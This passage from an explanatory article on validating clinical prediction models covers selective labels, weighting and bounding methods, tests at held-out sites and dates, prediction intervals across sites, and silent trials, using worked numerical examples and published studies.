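| STEMI, NSTEMI or unstable angina | 0.573 | 0.517 |

Unstable angina is a sudden shortage of blood to the heart without detectable damage to the muscle, and the ECG can look normal. Among untested patients, 34.3% of those in the lowest tenth of unstable-angina scores had an event, compared with 5.7% of those in the highest tenth. The models for heart attacks still worked. A single model for all three diagnoses was nearly useless because event rates were high at both ends of its scale.

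This is better evidence that the choice of target matters, because the patients and the outcome are the same for every model. It is less clear that selective testing caused the reversal. The unstable-angina model was already below 0.5 among catheterised patients, although treatment may have prevented some of their events. A simpler possible cause is that the three diagnoses don't overlap in the Chongqing data, so heart-attack patients apparently made up about 23% of the unstable-angina model's negative examples. The model would then learn to give heart-attack ECGs low scores even if doctors had tested everybody.

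Under either explanation, a developer with only ECGs should train on conditions that ECGs can show and check what happens to patients who were not tested.

### Weighting by the chance of a check

The usual correction is inverse-probability weighting, which weights each checked case by one divided by its chance of being checked. If doctors test a quarter of the patients in some group, each tested patient in that group counts as four.

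Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a model with a true AUROC of 0.84. The AUROC on labelled cases was 0.68 when hard cases were more likely to have labels, and 0.91 when easy cases were. Weighting brought both back to 0.84. When the chance of a check depended only on the label, the AUROC was right without weighting, but the positive predictive value and the calibration were wrong, so a team that looks only at AUROC could miss the problem.

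The weights can be combined with the ones for covariate shift. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, prove that, under four assumptions, a model's expected loss at a new site is

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{deploy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(X)}{P_{\text{train}}(X)}\cdot\frac{D}{P(D=1\mid X)}\cdot L\right]$$

where D is 1 for checked cases and 0 for the rest, and L is the loss. In the earlier example of a hospital with many older patients, each older patient had a weight of 3.5. If the original hospital had tested only half of its older patients, each tested one would need a weight of 7.

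Two of the four assumptions are that every kind of case had some chance of being checked, and that the training data include every kind of case found at the new site. The other two are that the recorded details account for all the reasons for checking that are related to the outcome, and that the sites differ only by covariate shift. Ulichney and Coston note that the last two cannot be tested directly from the data.

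In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, weighting failed when some reasons for testing were unrecorded. Training with weights estimated from the model's input alone gave an AUROC of 0.378 among untested patients, the same as training without weights. Training with the true testing probabilities, which also depended on clinical signs missing from the model's input, raised it to 0.638, but real hospitals rarely know those probabilities.

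Some kinds of cases are never checked, so they have no outcomes to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. They propose using the experts' decision as the label wherever experts almost always decide the same way. These labels are correct only if the experts are right. Chang and Wiens add that sharp testing rules cause problems for reweighting even when no group is entirely missing, because a few unusual cases get very large weights.

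### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid estimating the missing outcomes by using differences in how often judges release people. Their method, contraction, can compare a model with human judges even if the judges act on information that nobody recorded. It requires that cases go to judges more or less at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix.

Say two judges each handle 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 fail to come back to court. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 56 fail to come back. Contraction tests the model at the strict judge's release rate:

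1. Start with the 900 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known.
2. Remove the 200 whom the model rates as riskiest, leaving 700.
3. Count the failures among those 700. If there are 42, the model's choices led to fewer failures than the strict judge's 56.

The calculation leaves out the 100 defendants the lenient judge jailed. The model might have released some of them, so the 42 reflects the judge's decisions as well as the model's. Contraction also can't test a release rate above 90%, and its estimate becomes noisy if the most lenient judge handled few cases.

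Chen and colleagues treat the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes who gets a label but has no other connection with the outcome. With two judges, the estimated failure rate for all defendants is the difference in failures divided by the difference in releases:

$$\frac{0.090-0.056}{0.90-0.70} = 17\%$$

Releasing 200 more people led to 34 more failures, and the estimate extends that rate to everyone. The estimate is correct only if the unrecorded traits that make the lenient judge more willing than the strict one to release someone are unrelated to the risk of failure. This is hard to believe, since the extra 200 are presumably borderline cases. Chen and colleagues describe the assumptions needed for an exact answer as overly strong, and derive a range of possible values for when those assumptions fail.

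### Bounds in place of a single figure

The judges' records put bounds on the failure rate without any assumption about the jailed defendants. The lenient judge's caseload had 90 known failures and 100 unknown outcomes, so the failure rate for everyone in it is between 9% and 19%. The strict judge's range is wider, 5.6% to 35.6%, because more outcomes are missing. Because defendants were randomly assigned to judges, both ranges must contain the true rate for the whole pool, apart from sampling error. The lenient judge's range lies entirely within the strict judge's, so the combined range is 9% to 19%.

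Sometimes such a range is too wide to show which of two models is better. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which only a quarter of cases have labels, half of them 0 and half 1. A model that always predicts 0 and a model that always predicts 1 look equally good on the labeled cases. If all the hidden labels are 0, the first model is wrong about 12.5% of all cases and the second about 87.5%. If all the hidden labels are 1, these error rates are reversed.

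The analyst can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much the odds of an outcome differ between checked and unchecked cases with the same recorded details. Mansouri calls this limit Γ. Among people the lenient judge released, 10% failed to come back, which is odds of 1 to 9. If Γ = 2, the odds for jailed defendants are between half and twice that, so 5% to 18% of them would have failed to come back, and the overall rate is between 9.5% and 10.8%.

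This range excludes the 17% from the instrumental-variable method. For 17% to be right, 80 of the 100 jailed defendants would have had to fail, and Γ would have to be at least 36. An analyst could therefore arrive at 10% or 17% from the same records, depending on which assumption they find more believable. A narrow range mainly reflects a small limit on Γ, which has to come from knowledge of the field or from extra labels.

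Mansouri also asks which missing labels would be most useful to recover, focusing on a model's largest errors. He tested this on loans with known repayments, some of which he hid. Recovering about 16% of the hidden labels removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity when his method chose the labels, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random. This comparison understates the value of random recovery, because the calculation keeps the same limit Γ for the labels that stay hidden and so doesn't use the fact that a random sample is representative of them.

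Even wide bounds can support a decision. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) consider an algorithm already in use and two groups of people. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they show how to detect when a better algorithm must exist whatever the hidden labels are, and how to construct one that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair.

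A related method covers people who are missing from the data altogether. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) estimates the worst loss a hospital's model could have in the wider population. The method requires full population data on only some of the traits that affect who attends the hospital, such as income and education, plus averages and variances for the rest. The bound still depends on finding the remaining traits in the hospital's own data.

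### Checking some of the unchecked cases at random

Checking a random sample of cases replaces these assumptions with data. Suppose a city has 11,000 restaurants, and inspectors visit the 1,000 with the most complaints. They find violations in 400. A model had flagged 360 of those 400, so its sensitivity appears to be 90%.

The city then inspects a random 5% of the other 10,000 restaurants, or 500, and finds 20 violations, 8 of which the model had flagged. Each restaurant had a 1 in 20 chance of a visit, so each one inspected gets a weight of 20. This gives an estimate of 400 violations among the 10,000, 160 of them flagged. Across the whole city, the model flagged an estimated 520 of 800 violations, a sensitivity of 65%.

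The weights matter because simply pooling the 1,500 visits would give 368 out of 420, or 88%. The method works whatever made inspectors choose the first 1,000, because the city set the chance of a visit for the rest. But the estimate is noisy. If inspectors had found two more violations that the model missed, it would have been 62%. A later section covers how many cases such an audit needs.

### When the model decides who gets a label

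Deployment can create selective labels even where there were none before. Corbin and colleagues trained three models on records from Stanford's hospitals and clinics, each to predict whether the result of one blood test (hematocrit, troponin I or sodium) would be abnormal. The models were meant to advise doctors against ordering tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the advice, those tests are not run and have no labels, so the models can be scored only on the cases that are harder to predict.

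Out of 1,000 orders, the model might be confident about 800 and right about 760 of them, and unsure about 200 and right about 140 of them. Its true accuracy would be 90%. If doctors then stopped ordering the 800 predictable tests, the hospital would see results only for the other 200, and measured accuracy would fall to 70% although the model had not changed. In simulated deployments of the three models, Corbin and colleagues found that the AUROC on the remaining labelled cases was up to 20% too low. They point out that a team could scrap a successful tool because of this.

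Their proposed workflow withholds some alerts at random:

1. When a doctor orders a test, the model predicts the result.
2. If the model is confident, the system shows an alert advising against the test, except in a random 5% of cases.
3. Tests with a withheld alert go ahead, and each result gets a weight of 20.
4. Tests the model was unsure about go ahead as usual, with a weight of 1.
5. If a doctor sees an alert and orders the test anyway, the evaluation ignores the result, because the doctor may have had reasons that the records don't contain.

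In the example, the system withholds 40 of the 800 alerts, and the model should be correct on 38 of those tests. The weighted count is 38 × 20 + 140 = 900 correct out of 1,000, which is the true accuracy. In the simulations, the weighted AUROC matched the true one on average at every setting, but it varied more as the share of withheld alerts got smaller. Under this workflow, 5% of the predictable tests still take place. The researchers have only simulated it, on past orders whose results they already knew.

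When a model determines which outcomes are observed, its mistakes can go unnoticed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes decision-makers who publish a model, accept people based on its scores, and see outcomes only for those they accept. If a bank's model wrongly gives all self-employed applicants low scores, the bank never lends to them and never learns that they would have repaid. Retraining on accepted customers can't correct the mistake, but approving a few loans at random could reveal it.

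Random checks are sometimes unacceptable. A court can't release murder suspects at random, and a hospital shouldn't catheterise healthy people to evaluate software. A hospital may be able to recover missing outcomes by linking its records to those of other hospitals that later treated its patients. In other cases the outcome never happens. When doctors end a comatose patient's life support because they expect no recovery, nobody can observe whether the patient would have recovered. For such cases, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) proposes scoring the model against experts' guesses of what would have happened, separately from the cases with known outcomes. But the experts may share the mistaken beliefs that led doctors to end treatment.

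## Testing on whole sites the model has not seen

A developer whose data come from several hospitals, years or labellers can hold out all the data from one of them at a time. This can expose some of the changes that random folds hide.

### Splitting by site, date or labeller

In leave-one-site-out validation, a developer with data from five hospitals trains a model on four of them, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each hospital has been the test set. This is k-fold cross-validation with hospitals as the folds. The training data contain nothing from the test hospital, so a shortcut that works only at the other four hospitals won't raise the test score. The developer can't tell from a low score alone what caused it, because the equipment, the patients and the people who supply the labels all change together.

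Temporal validation splits the data by date. If a hospital replaced its scanner in January 2024, training on data from 2020–2023 and testing on data from 2024 shows how well the model works with the new scanner. The test can also reveal the effects of other changes at the hospital between the two periods, such as changes in its patients, staff or record-keeping rules. It doesn't show how the model would perform at other hospitals or after changes that come later than the last record.

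Splitting the data by labeller means training the model on some people's labels and testing it on another person's. This can reveal that the model has learned the first group's labelling habits, but only if all the labellers had similar cases. If one consultant grades emergencies and another grades routine check-ups, a drop in the score could come from differences between the consultants or between their patients.

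Baygin and colleagues recommend choosing the split based on what will be new at deployment. A hospital group that will use a model only at its existing hospitals can mix their data across folds, as long as no patient appears in both the training and test data, and add a test on data from later dates. A company that sells to new hospitals has to hold out whole hospitals. Baygin and colleagues advise against averaging the two scores because they measure performance in different settings.

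If the developer holds out the fifth hospital but tunes the model with random folds across the other four, the score on the fifth is still valid, but the tuning may have selected settings that make the model rely on shortcuts. Holding out whole hospitals during tuning as well reduces this risk.

External-site validation tests a finished, unchanged model at a site that contributed nothing to its development. This is stricter than leave-one-site-out validation, which tests five models, none of which the developer will deploy. The developer has usually also seen data from all five hospitals when deciding which inputs to use and how to clean them. In *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*, Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023) advise freezing the algorithm before anyone collects or unmasks the test data, and keeping those data from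 the developers. All three work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

It matters that the model is tested unchanged. *Generalizability of machine learning for classification of schizophrenia* describes a classifier that reads brain scans. Its accuracy was 73% in cross-validation at one site and 55% at a second site with a different scanner, which was not significantly better than chance. Updating the method with unlabelled scans from elsewhere raised accuracy to 70%. The update was useful, but the 70% applies only to the updated model and doesn't show how either version would perform at a third site.

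### Five trials of schizophrenia drugs

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of testing the same kind of model. The models were meant to predict which people with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks in a drug trial. Remission meant that eight core symptoms were mild or absent on PANSS, a standard rating scale.

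The researchers used five trials of antipsychotic drugs, each of which randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. One trial enrolled adults in their first episode, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. The trials ran at 194 sites on four continents, and 1,513 patients had ratings at the start and week four. They had 217 predictors for each patient, including age, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, blood and urine tests, and whether the patient received the drug.

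The model was an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful predictors, often to zero. Chekroud and colleagues tried 400 combinations of the two settings that control the shrinking. For each combination, they ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times with new random folds. They then scored the chosen models in four ways, each time using balanced accuracy, for which 0.5 is chance.

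| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the patients used for training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Cross-validation showed the fall from 0.72 to 0.60, which is overfitting, but not the further fall to 0.54, which removed more than half of the remaining advantage over chance. Training on four trials at once did not help, even though it gave the model more patients and more variety. The pattern was the same with three other definitions of a good outcome and with a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can capture more complicated relationships.

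Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that the patients differed too much, since the diagnosis of schizophrenia covers people at very different stages of illness. But the models also did poorly between the most similar trials. The only three pairs that beat chance were among the three trials of adults aged 18 and over, and that result was not consistent under the other definitions of outcome.

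Another possibility is that the trials did not collect the right data, or did not collect enough. For example, they had no information on patients' social circumstances, which earlier work had found useful for predicting outcomes in a first episode of psychosis.

The last explanation is that outcomes depend on each trial's context, such as how it recruited patients and delivered treatment. Like the meal in the fasting example, these conditions never vary within a trial, so the model can't learn their effect. Chekroud and colleagues point out that large companies ran all five trials to similar standards, so ordinary clinics probably differ more from one another than these trials did.

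### Different trials or too many predictors

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, propose a simpler cause, which is that with 217 predictors and at most 1,414 training patients, the model may have been unable to separate the few useful predictors from the many useless ones. That would produce poor scores even if all the trials were alike.

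To test this, they obtained 18 placebo-controlled trials from the same archive, including the original five. They mixed the patients together and drew training and test sets at random, in the same sizes Chekroud and colleagues had used, so differences between trials could not explain a poor result. With 33 predictors (30 symptom ratings, age, sex and treatment), the elastic net's balanced accuracy averaged 0.58. When they added 184 columns of random noise, for a total of 217 predictors, accuracy fell to 0.54. Adding 104 columns of noise lowered a random forest's balanced accuracy from 0.61 to 0.53.

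Useless predictors alone can therefore explain a score of 0.54. They don't as easily explain the 0.60 in cross-validation, because those models had the same 217 predictors and even fewer training patients. Part of the 0.60 may be optimism, because the best of 400 settings was scored on the same folds used to select it. The rest may come from patterns that held only within one trial, as Chekroud and colleagues suspected.

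Hieronymus and colleagues also held out each of the 18 trials in turn. In 16 of them, a combination of five models scored within the range expected for a random set of patients of the same size. Chance would put about one trial in 18 outside a 95% range, so this is decent evidence that the trials did not differ drastically, although the ranges for small trials are wide. On three further trials not used in training, the combined model scored 0.68.

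There are reasons to be cautious about the 0.68. Those three trials had no placebo group, fewer dropouts and a slightly higher remission rate. The researchers chose the 33 predictors partly because these had looked promising in preliminary analyses. They acknowledge that the model may rely on something trivial, such as patients being more likely to reach remission if they start close to the threshold for it. They consider their scores far too low for clinical use.

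A later study of antipsychotic response found little or no drop in performance between samples. Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, trained models on 594 people with established schizophrenia and on 323 people in a first episode of psychosis, then tested each group's models on the other group. For remission after three months, balanced accuracy was 62.4–69% in cross-validation and 63.5–65.7% in the other group. Models with only eight or nine variables did about as well, at 65.3%. Predictions of symptom severity generalized less well, with correlations of 0.4–0.68 within the samples and 0.4–0.5 between them. Performance also differed by sex, ethnicity and medication, so a good average in the other sample did not mean the models worked equally well for everyone.

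Models for routine care can also perform well at sites they were not trained on. *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care* used data on 6,452 patients from three Dutch organisations. The researchers trained a model at each organisation and tested it at the other two. AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.80 both in cross-validation and at the other organisations.

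A developer could not have told from the cross-validation scores which schizophrenia models would generalize. The scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.67 in the original five trials and from 0.62 to 0.69 in the study by Coutts and colleagues, so a model scoring 0.65 could have come from either set.

### The number of sites is the sample size

A test across sites has two sample sizes. The number of patients determines how precisely the developer can estimate the model's accuracy at each site, while the number of sites, which is usually tiny, determines how well the results generalize to a new site.

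Baygin and colleagues constructed an example with three medical centres, each of which supplied 200 examinations, half of them positive. The centres used different devices, which affected several of the inputs. Ten-fold cross-validation with the centres mixed gave an accuracy of 93.0%. When each centre was left out of training in turn and used for testing, accuracy was 89%, 80% and 61%, an average of 76.7%.

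Treating the 600 examinations as the sample gives a narrow 95% interval of about 73% to 80%, but the results from two of the three centres fall outside it. The interval is for the average among new patients at these three centres and can't be used to predict the result at a fourth.

For a fourth centre, the right tool is a prediction interval, which should contain the next site's score 95% of the time:

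$$\bar{x} \ \pm\ t_{0.975,\,K-1}\; s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{K}}$$

Here K is the number of sites, x̄ is their average score, and s is the standard deviation of the scores, which is 14.3 points in this example. The multiplier t grows as the number of sites shrinks, and is 4.303 for three sites. Under the square root, the 1 stands for the next site's own departure from the average, and 1/K for the error in the average itself. The margin is therefore

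$$4.303 \times 14.3 \times \sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 71 \text{ points}$$

The interval runs from about 6% to an impossible 148%. Guessing would be right half the time, so we can't rule out from three centres that the model would do worse than guessing at a fourth. The formula assumes that the centres are a random sample from a population whose scores follow a bell curve, and an upper limit of 148% shows that this assumption fits the data poorly. Baygin and colleagues warn that such intervals are unstable with three centres and prefer to report every centre's result and the range. Either way, accuracy varies a great deal between centres, and three results are little guide to how low it can go.

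More patients would hardly help. With 200 examinations per centre, chance differences between patients account for only about 3 of the 14.3 points. If each centre supplied a million examinations, the standard deviation would still be about 14.0. More centres do help, as the following margins show if the standard deviation stays at 14.3:

| Number of sites | Margin for the average over all sites | Margin for the next site |
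|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±36 points | ±71 points |
| 5 | ±18 points | ±43 points |
| 10 | ±10 points | ±34 points |
| 30 | ±5 points | ±30 points |

The margin for the average keeps shrinking as sites are added, but the margin for the next site never falls below about 28 points because the sites themselves differ by that much. To narrow that second margin further, the developer has to find out why the third centre scored 61% and fix the cause, or learn to recognise similar centres in advance.

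When sites differ in size, evaluators also have to choose between pooling all the patients and averaging the sites' scores. Suppose a model is right about 90% of 9,000 patients at a large hospital and 60% of 500 patients at each of two small ones. Pooling gives 87%, while averaging the three hospitals gives 70%. The pooled figure estimates accuracy for a random patient from this mixture, but the average is more useful to a buyer who runs one hospital of unknown type. Baygin and colleagues recommend reporting both when sizes differ, along with each site's score.

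Leaving out a site also fails when every positive case came from one hospital, as in the early COVID-19 datasets, because holding out that hospital leaves no positives to learn from. Splitting such a dataset differently does not fix it.

### How often researchers run these tests

Most recently published kidney-disease models appear not to have been tested at a new site. In *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 169 studies of such models published since 2021. They found no clearly identifiable independent test in 136 of them. Another 12 tested on a held-back part of the same patient group, 17 tested at another place or institution, four used an independent outside cohort, and none used temporal validation.

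The review searched a single database, and its categories depend on what each study reported, so it may have missed some tests. Even so, 21 studies with an outside test is a low number for a field that has produced so many models. Performance tended to be lower in the outside tests. One model's AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.85, and another's C-index, a measure like AUROC for outcomes that occur over time, fell from 0.903 to 0.851.

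Hospital models for delirium, a state of sudden confusion, have a better record. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies, 15 of which used a single centre. Twenty-four studies reported how well the model ranked patients in internal tests, and 12 reported this for external tests.

External validation appears to be rare in psychiatry, as it is in kidney disease. *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* cites a review of 153 machine learning applications in mental health, in which 13.7% of the studies attempted external validation. *Sampling inequalities affect generalization of neuroimaging-based diagnostic classifiers in psychiatry* reports that 15.76% of models that diagnose psychiatric conditions from brain scans were tested on independent samples.

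### Whether external validation should be the standard

Chen, Lu and Simonetti see internal validation as only a starting point and consider external validation more objective. They are wary of both random splits and tests at the training site. Their ideal test data come from many health systems in different regions and overlap little with the training data in place or time. Chekroud and colleagues go further and recommend being sceptical of any predictive model that has not been validated on an independent sample.

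Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, argue that passing a test at one or a few outside sites proves much less than people think. Researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, and these may not resemble the places that will use the model. Many models also use inputs that reflect both how ill the patient is and how the hospital works. Youssef and colleagues say that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how, since the patients and the care differ so much.

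They propose recurring local validation, which works as follows:

1. Before using a model, each hospital tests it on its own past records.
2. The hospital then runs the model on current patients without showing staff the output, and compares the predictions with what happens.
3. It adjusts the model using these local data.
4. It repeats the evaluation at intervals for as long as the model is in use.

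Software companies already monitor and retrain their models this way. A hospital can also measure what no outside test could, such as how its own staff respond to the model's advice and whether the advice disrupts their work.

Simple arithmetic supports Youssef and colleagues' view that testing at a single outside site is not enough. If a model fails at one hospital in five, a test at one randomly chosen hospital misses the problem 80% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one hospital where the model fails, the developer needs to test at 14 randomly chosen hospitals, or 29 if the model fails at one in ten. A failure is far more informative than a pass, because one outside hospital where the model clearly fails is enough to refute a claim that it works everywhere.

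Small hospitals may have too few cases to validate a model precisely on local data. If a hospital sees 40 cases of a disease each year and the model catches 80% of them, the 95% confidence interval for that rate after one year is about 12 points either side. Narrowing it to 5 points takes roughly 250 cases, or six years, by which time the equipment or the patients may have changed. The hospital also needs people who can run the evaluation. If it adjusts the model on local data, it needs more data to test the adjusted version, because the cases used for the adjustment are now training cases.

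Ning, Volovici and colleagues (2023), in *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare*, also want the test to match the intended use, but they define that use more broadly than a single hospital. A model built for a whole country can be fairly tested there on data from later years or from hospitals that supplied no training data. A poor score in a very different country may only reflect the differences between the countries, and a good score there may be luck.

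One example is a German score that predicts whether a patient's heart will restart after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The heart restarted in 43.8% of the German cases but in only 8.2% of cases in a group of Asian countries, where researchers had to change the score's baseline before its probabilities were usable. But a restart rate close to Germany's was a poor guide to whether the score would work. In two European studies with rates of 44% and 50%, its probabilities were inaccurate for some groups of patients, while in another with a rate of 28% they were accurate.

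Much of this dispute comes from people making different decisions. A hospital about to switch on a model should give most weight to its own recent data, because that is the site it cares about. A regulator approving the model for thousands of hospitals can't wait for each one to run a study, so it needs results from enough outside sites to see how widely performance varies. Neither side defends the common practice of testing at a single convenient outside hospital and calling the model validated.

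### Choosing sites for an expected shift

A developer who can test at only a few sites can choose them to reflect a change that seems likely at deployment, rather than for convenience. According to *Sampling inequalities affect generalization of neuroimaging-based diagnostic classifiers in psychiatry*, the average accuracy of brain-scan models was 82.69% on independent samples from the same country and 72.83% on samples from other countries. The two averages cover different sets of models, so the gap may have other causes, but it suggests that a nearby outside sample can be too easy a test.

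*Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts* (Bouyamourn, 2026) gives a formal method for choosing sites for experiments that measure a policy's effect in several places. A developer choosing where to test a model faces a similar problem. The researcher first specifies how the eventual population might differ from the available sites. For example, the schools that eventually adopt a teaching method may be poorer than those available for the study. The method then selects the sites that minimize the worst mismatch across a range of populations shifted in that direction.

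In a simplified example, a researcher can use two of six available schools, where 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of pupils are poor. Each chosen school represents half of the population. The mismatch is the average gap, in percentage points, between the poverty rate of a school in the population and that of the chosen school that represents it.

- If the schools that adopt the method will be like these six, the best choice is the schools at 20% and 50%, with a mismatch of 6.7 points. If the adopting schools turn out to be 20 points poorer, the mismatch rises to 20.
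- The schools at 30% and 60% have a mismatch of 10 points in both cases, and less in between. They are the best choice for a researcher who expects a shift of anywhere from 0 to 20 points.

The second pair increases mismatch by 3.3 points if nothing changes and reduces it by 10 points if the full shift occurs. Bouyamourn tested the full method on two real experiments, one in Tennessee schools and one on small loans in rural Morocco, with simulated shifts in the population. Under the shifts he had specified, the method had lower average error than the existing methods he compared it with.

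The method assumes that effects change smoothly with the characteristics of a site, and it can guard only against recorded differences. It would not have selected a hospital for its different image file format unless file format was among the recorded characteristics. Scores from sites chosen to be difficult show how the model performs under one particular change. These sites are not a random sample, so a developer shouldn't include their scores in the prediction interval above or report their average as typical.

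### Outside sites that share a labelling rule

A model can pass tests at any number of outside sites and still be biased if the records at every site have the same bias. Suppose the surveying firm tests its damp model in another town, where the inspectors also record every panelled house as dry. The model's predictions match the new inspectors' records as perfectly as they matched the old ones, but it still misses every damp house with panelling. Testing the cost-based algorithm against another health system's costs could miss its bias in the same way.

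The schizophrenia trials all rated symptoms on PANSS, so if the scale misjudges some kinds of patient, the error counts as correct in every trial. Holding out one trial at a time can't reveal the error. The test that Ning and colleagues recommend can't reveal it either, because they advise keeping the definition of the outcome the same as in development.

Their reason for that advice is sensible, since a change of definition makes a low score hard to interpret. Suppose two hospitals both identify delirium from diagnostic codes, and staff at both rarely enter a code for patients who become quiet and withdrawn. A model trained at one hospital would miss those patients and still do well at the other. At a third hospital, where nurses check every patient at the bedside, its score would fall. But the third hospital also has different patients and different records, so the developer couldn't tell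 how much of the fall came from the labels. To find out, the developer would need bedside checks on a sample of patients at one of the first two hospitals, where only the labelling would change.

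## Testing on live cases with fresh labels

Records from other sites and later dates still have labels that were entered for another purpose and inputs that have since been cleaned and filed. To avoid these problems, a silent evaluation runs the model on live cases in its intended setting but hides its output from the people who act on those cases. If the people whose judgement will count in use then label a random sample of the cases, the model is tested under nearly the same conditions as in deployment, before its mistakes can harm anyone.

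### The steps of a silent evaluation

A town council wants a model to sort reports of street faults into urgent and routine. It builds the model from an archive of web forms that office clerks labelled, and cross-validation gives an error of 8%. In use, the reports will be transcripts of phone calls, and repair crews will decide which faults were really urgent. The council can test for both changes as follows:

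1. Freeze the model and the threshold above which it calls a report urgent. If the threshold suited only the archive's mix of reports, the model will call too many or too few live reports urgent.
2. Write down the expected result. If the error is still 8%, a random 400 live reports should contain about 32 mistakes, and 95% of such samples would contain between 21 and 43. A count of 60 is then clear evidence of a change, and nobody can argue afterwards that it was within the usual range.
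3. Run the model on live reports as they arrive, through the software it will use later. This exposes changes of format and fields that are still empty at the time of the prediction.
4. Store the output where nobody who handles the reports can see it. Otherwise, crews might go first to the faults the model called urgent, and its own influence on the outcomes could hide its errors.
5. Pick reports at random from everything that came in, including those that crews would never have visited. This exposes errors among the cases that selective labels leave out.
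6. Have the crews judge the sampled reports without seeing the model's answer. This exposes any difference between their standard and the clerks'.
7. Compare error rates across groups, such as districts or languages. This exposes a bias that the average hides.

The Toronto team fixed the kidney model's threshold beforehand, aiming for 90% sensitivity because a missed obstruction was the more harmful mistake. The silent trial could therefore show what results surgeons would have received from the model. After repairing the image format, Kwong and colleagues retrained the model on the old and new data together and ran a second silent trial on scans of 202 children. They needed the second trial because they had already used the first one's images to find the fault. In the second trial, the model had an AUROC of 0.91, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%.

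Some labels become available without anyone annotating the cases. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted how long children with heart conditions would stay in hospital. It made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024. Clinicians did not see the predictions, and the actual length of stay later served as the label.

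A silent run can also record problems that an accuracy score does not measure. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends measuring how often inputs are missing, how long predictions take, and how often the model is run on patients it was not built to handle.

### Why labellers must not see the model's answer

Teams may want to skip the blinding in step 6 because checking a model's answers seems easier than labelling from scratch. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how skipping it affects the score. They recruited 410 online workers to tag quotations from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people tagged each quotation, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers saw tags suggested by a language model, such as GPT-4, and others saw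 none.

The researchers scored GPT-4's tags with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its tags that were right with the share of the right tags that GPT-4 found. The tags scored 0.47 when judged by workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 when judged by workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The number of quotations under the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19.

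Agreement between labellers did not reveal this. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five workers chose rose from 8% to as much as 38% when the workers saw the suggestions. The task was subjective and the workers were not specialists, so experts with clear criteria may be harder to sway.

### What published silent trials leave out

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched three databases for studies published from 2015 to 2025 and found 891 articles, 75 of which met its criteria. Most reported technical scores such as AUROC and predictive values. Far fewer checked the output on site against the clinical truth, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The review also found relatively little about how staff would work with the tools or whether anyone had consulted the people affected.

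The missing checks matter because a silent trial tests the model on new inputs, but scoring its live predictions against the routine record keeps that record's mistakes, such as inspectors always recording the panelled houses as dry.

Seventy-five studies in a decade is very few when researchers publish about 10,000 new clinical prediction models each year, according to an estimate cited in *From bedside to bench* (Si, Collins and colleagues, 2026). Some hospitals probably run silent trials without publishing them, which would make the true number of trials higher.

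The review is part of the work of CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, an international group developing guidance for silent trials. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) make the group's case. They argue that a silent trial can fill a major gap in knowledge, how a tool performs where staff will use it, while also testing data security, alarm thresholds, the fit with staff routines and fairness to local patients. Melissa McCradden, who leads the group and calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard" in the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*, came to this view at the Toronto hospital that tested the kidney model.

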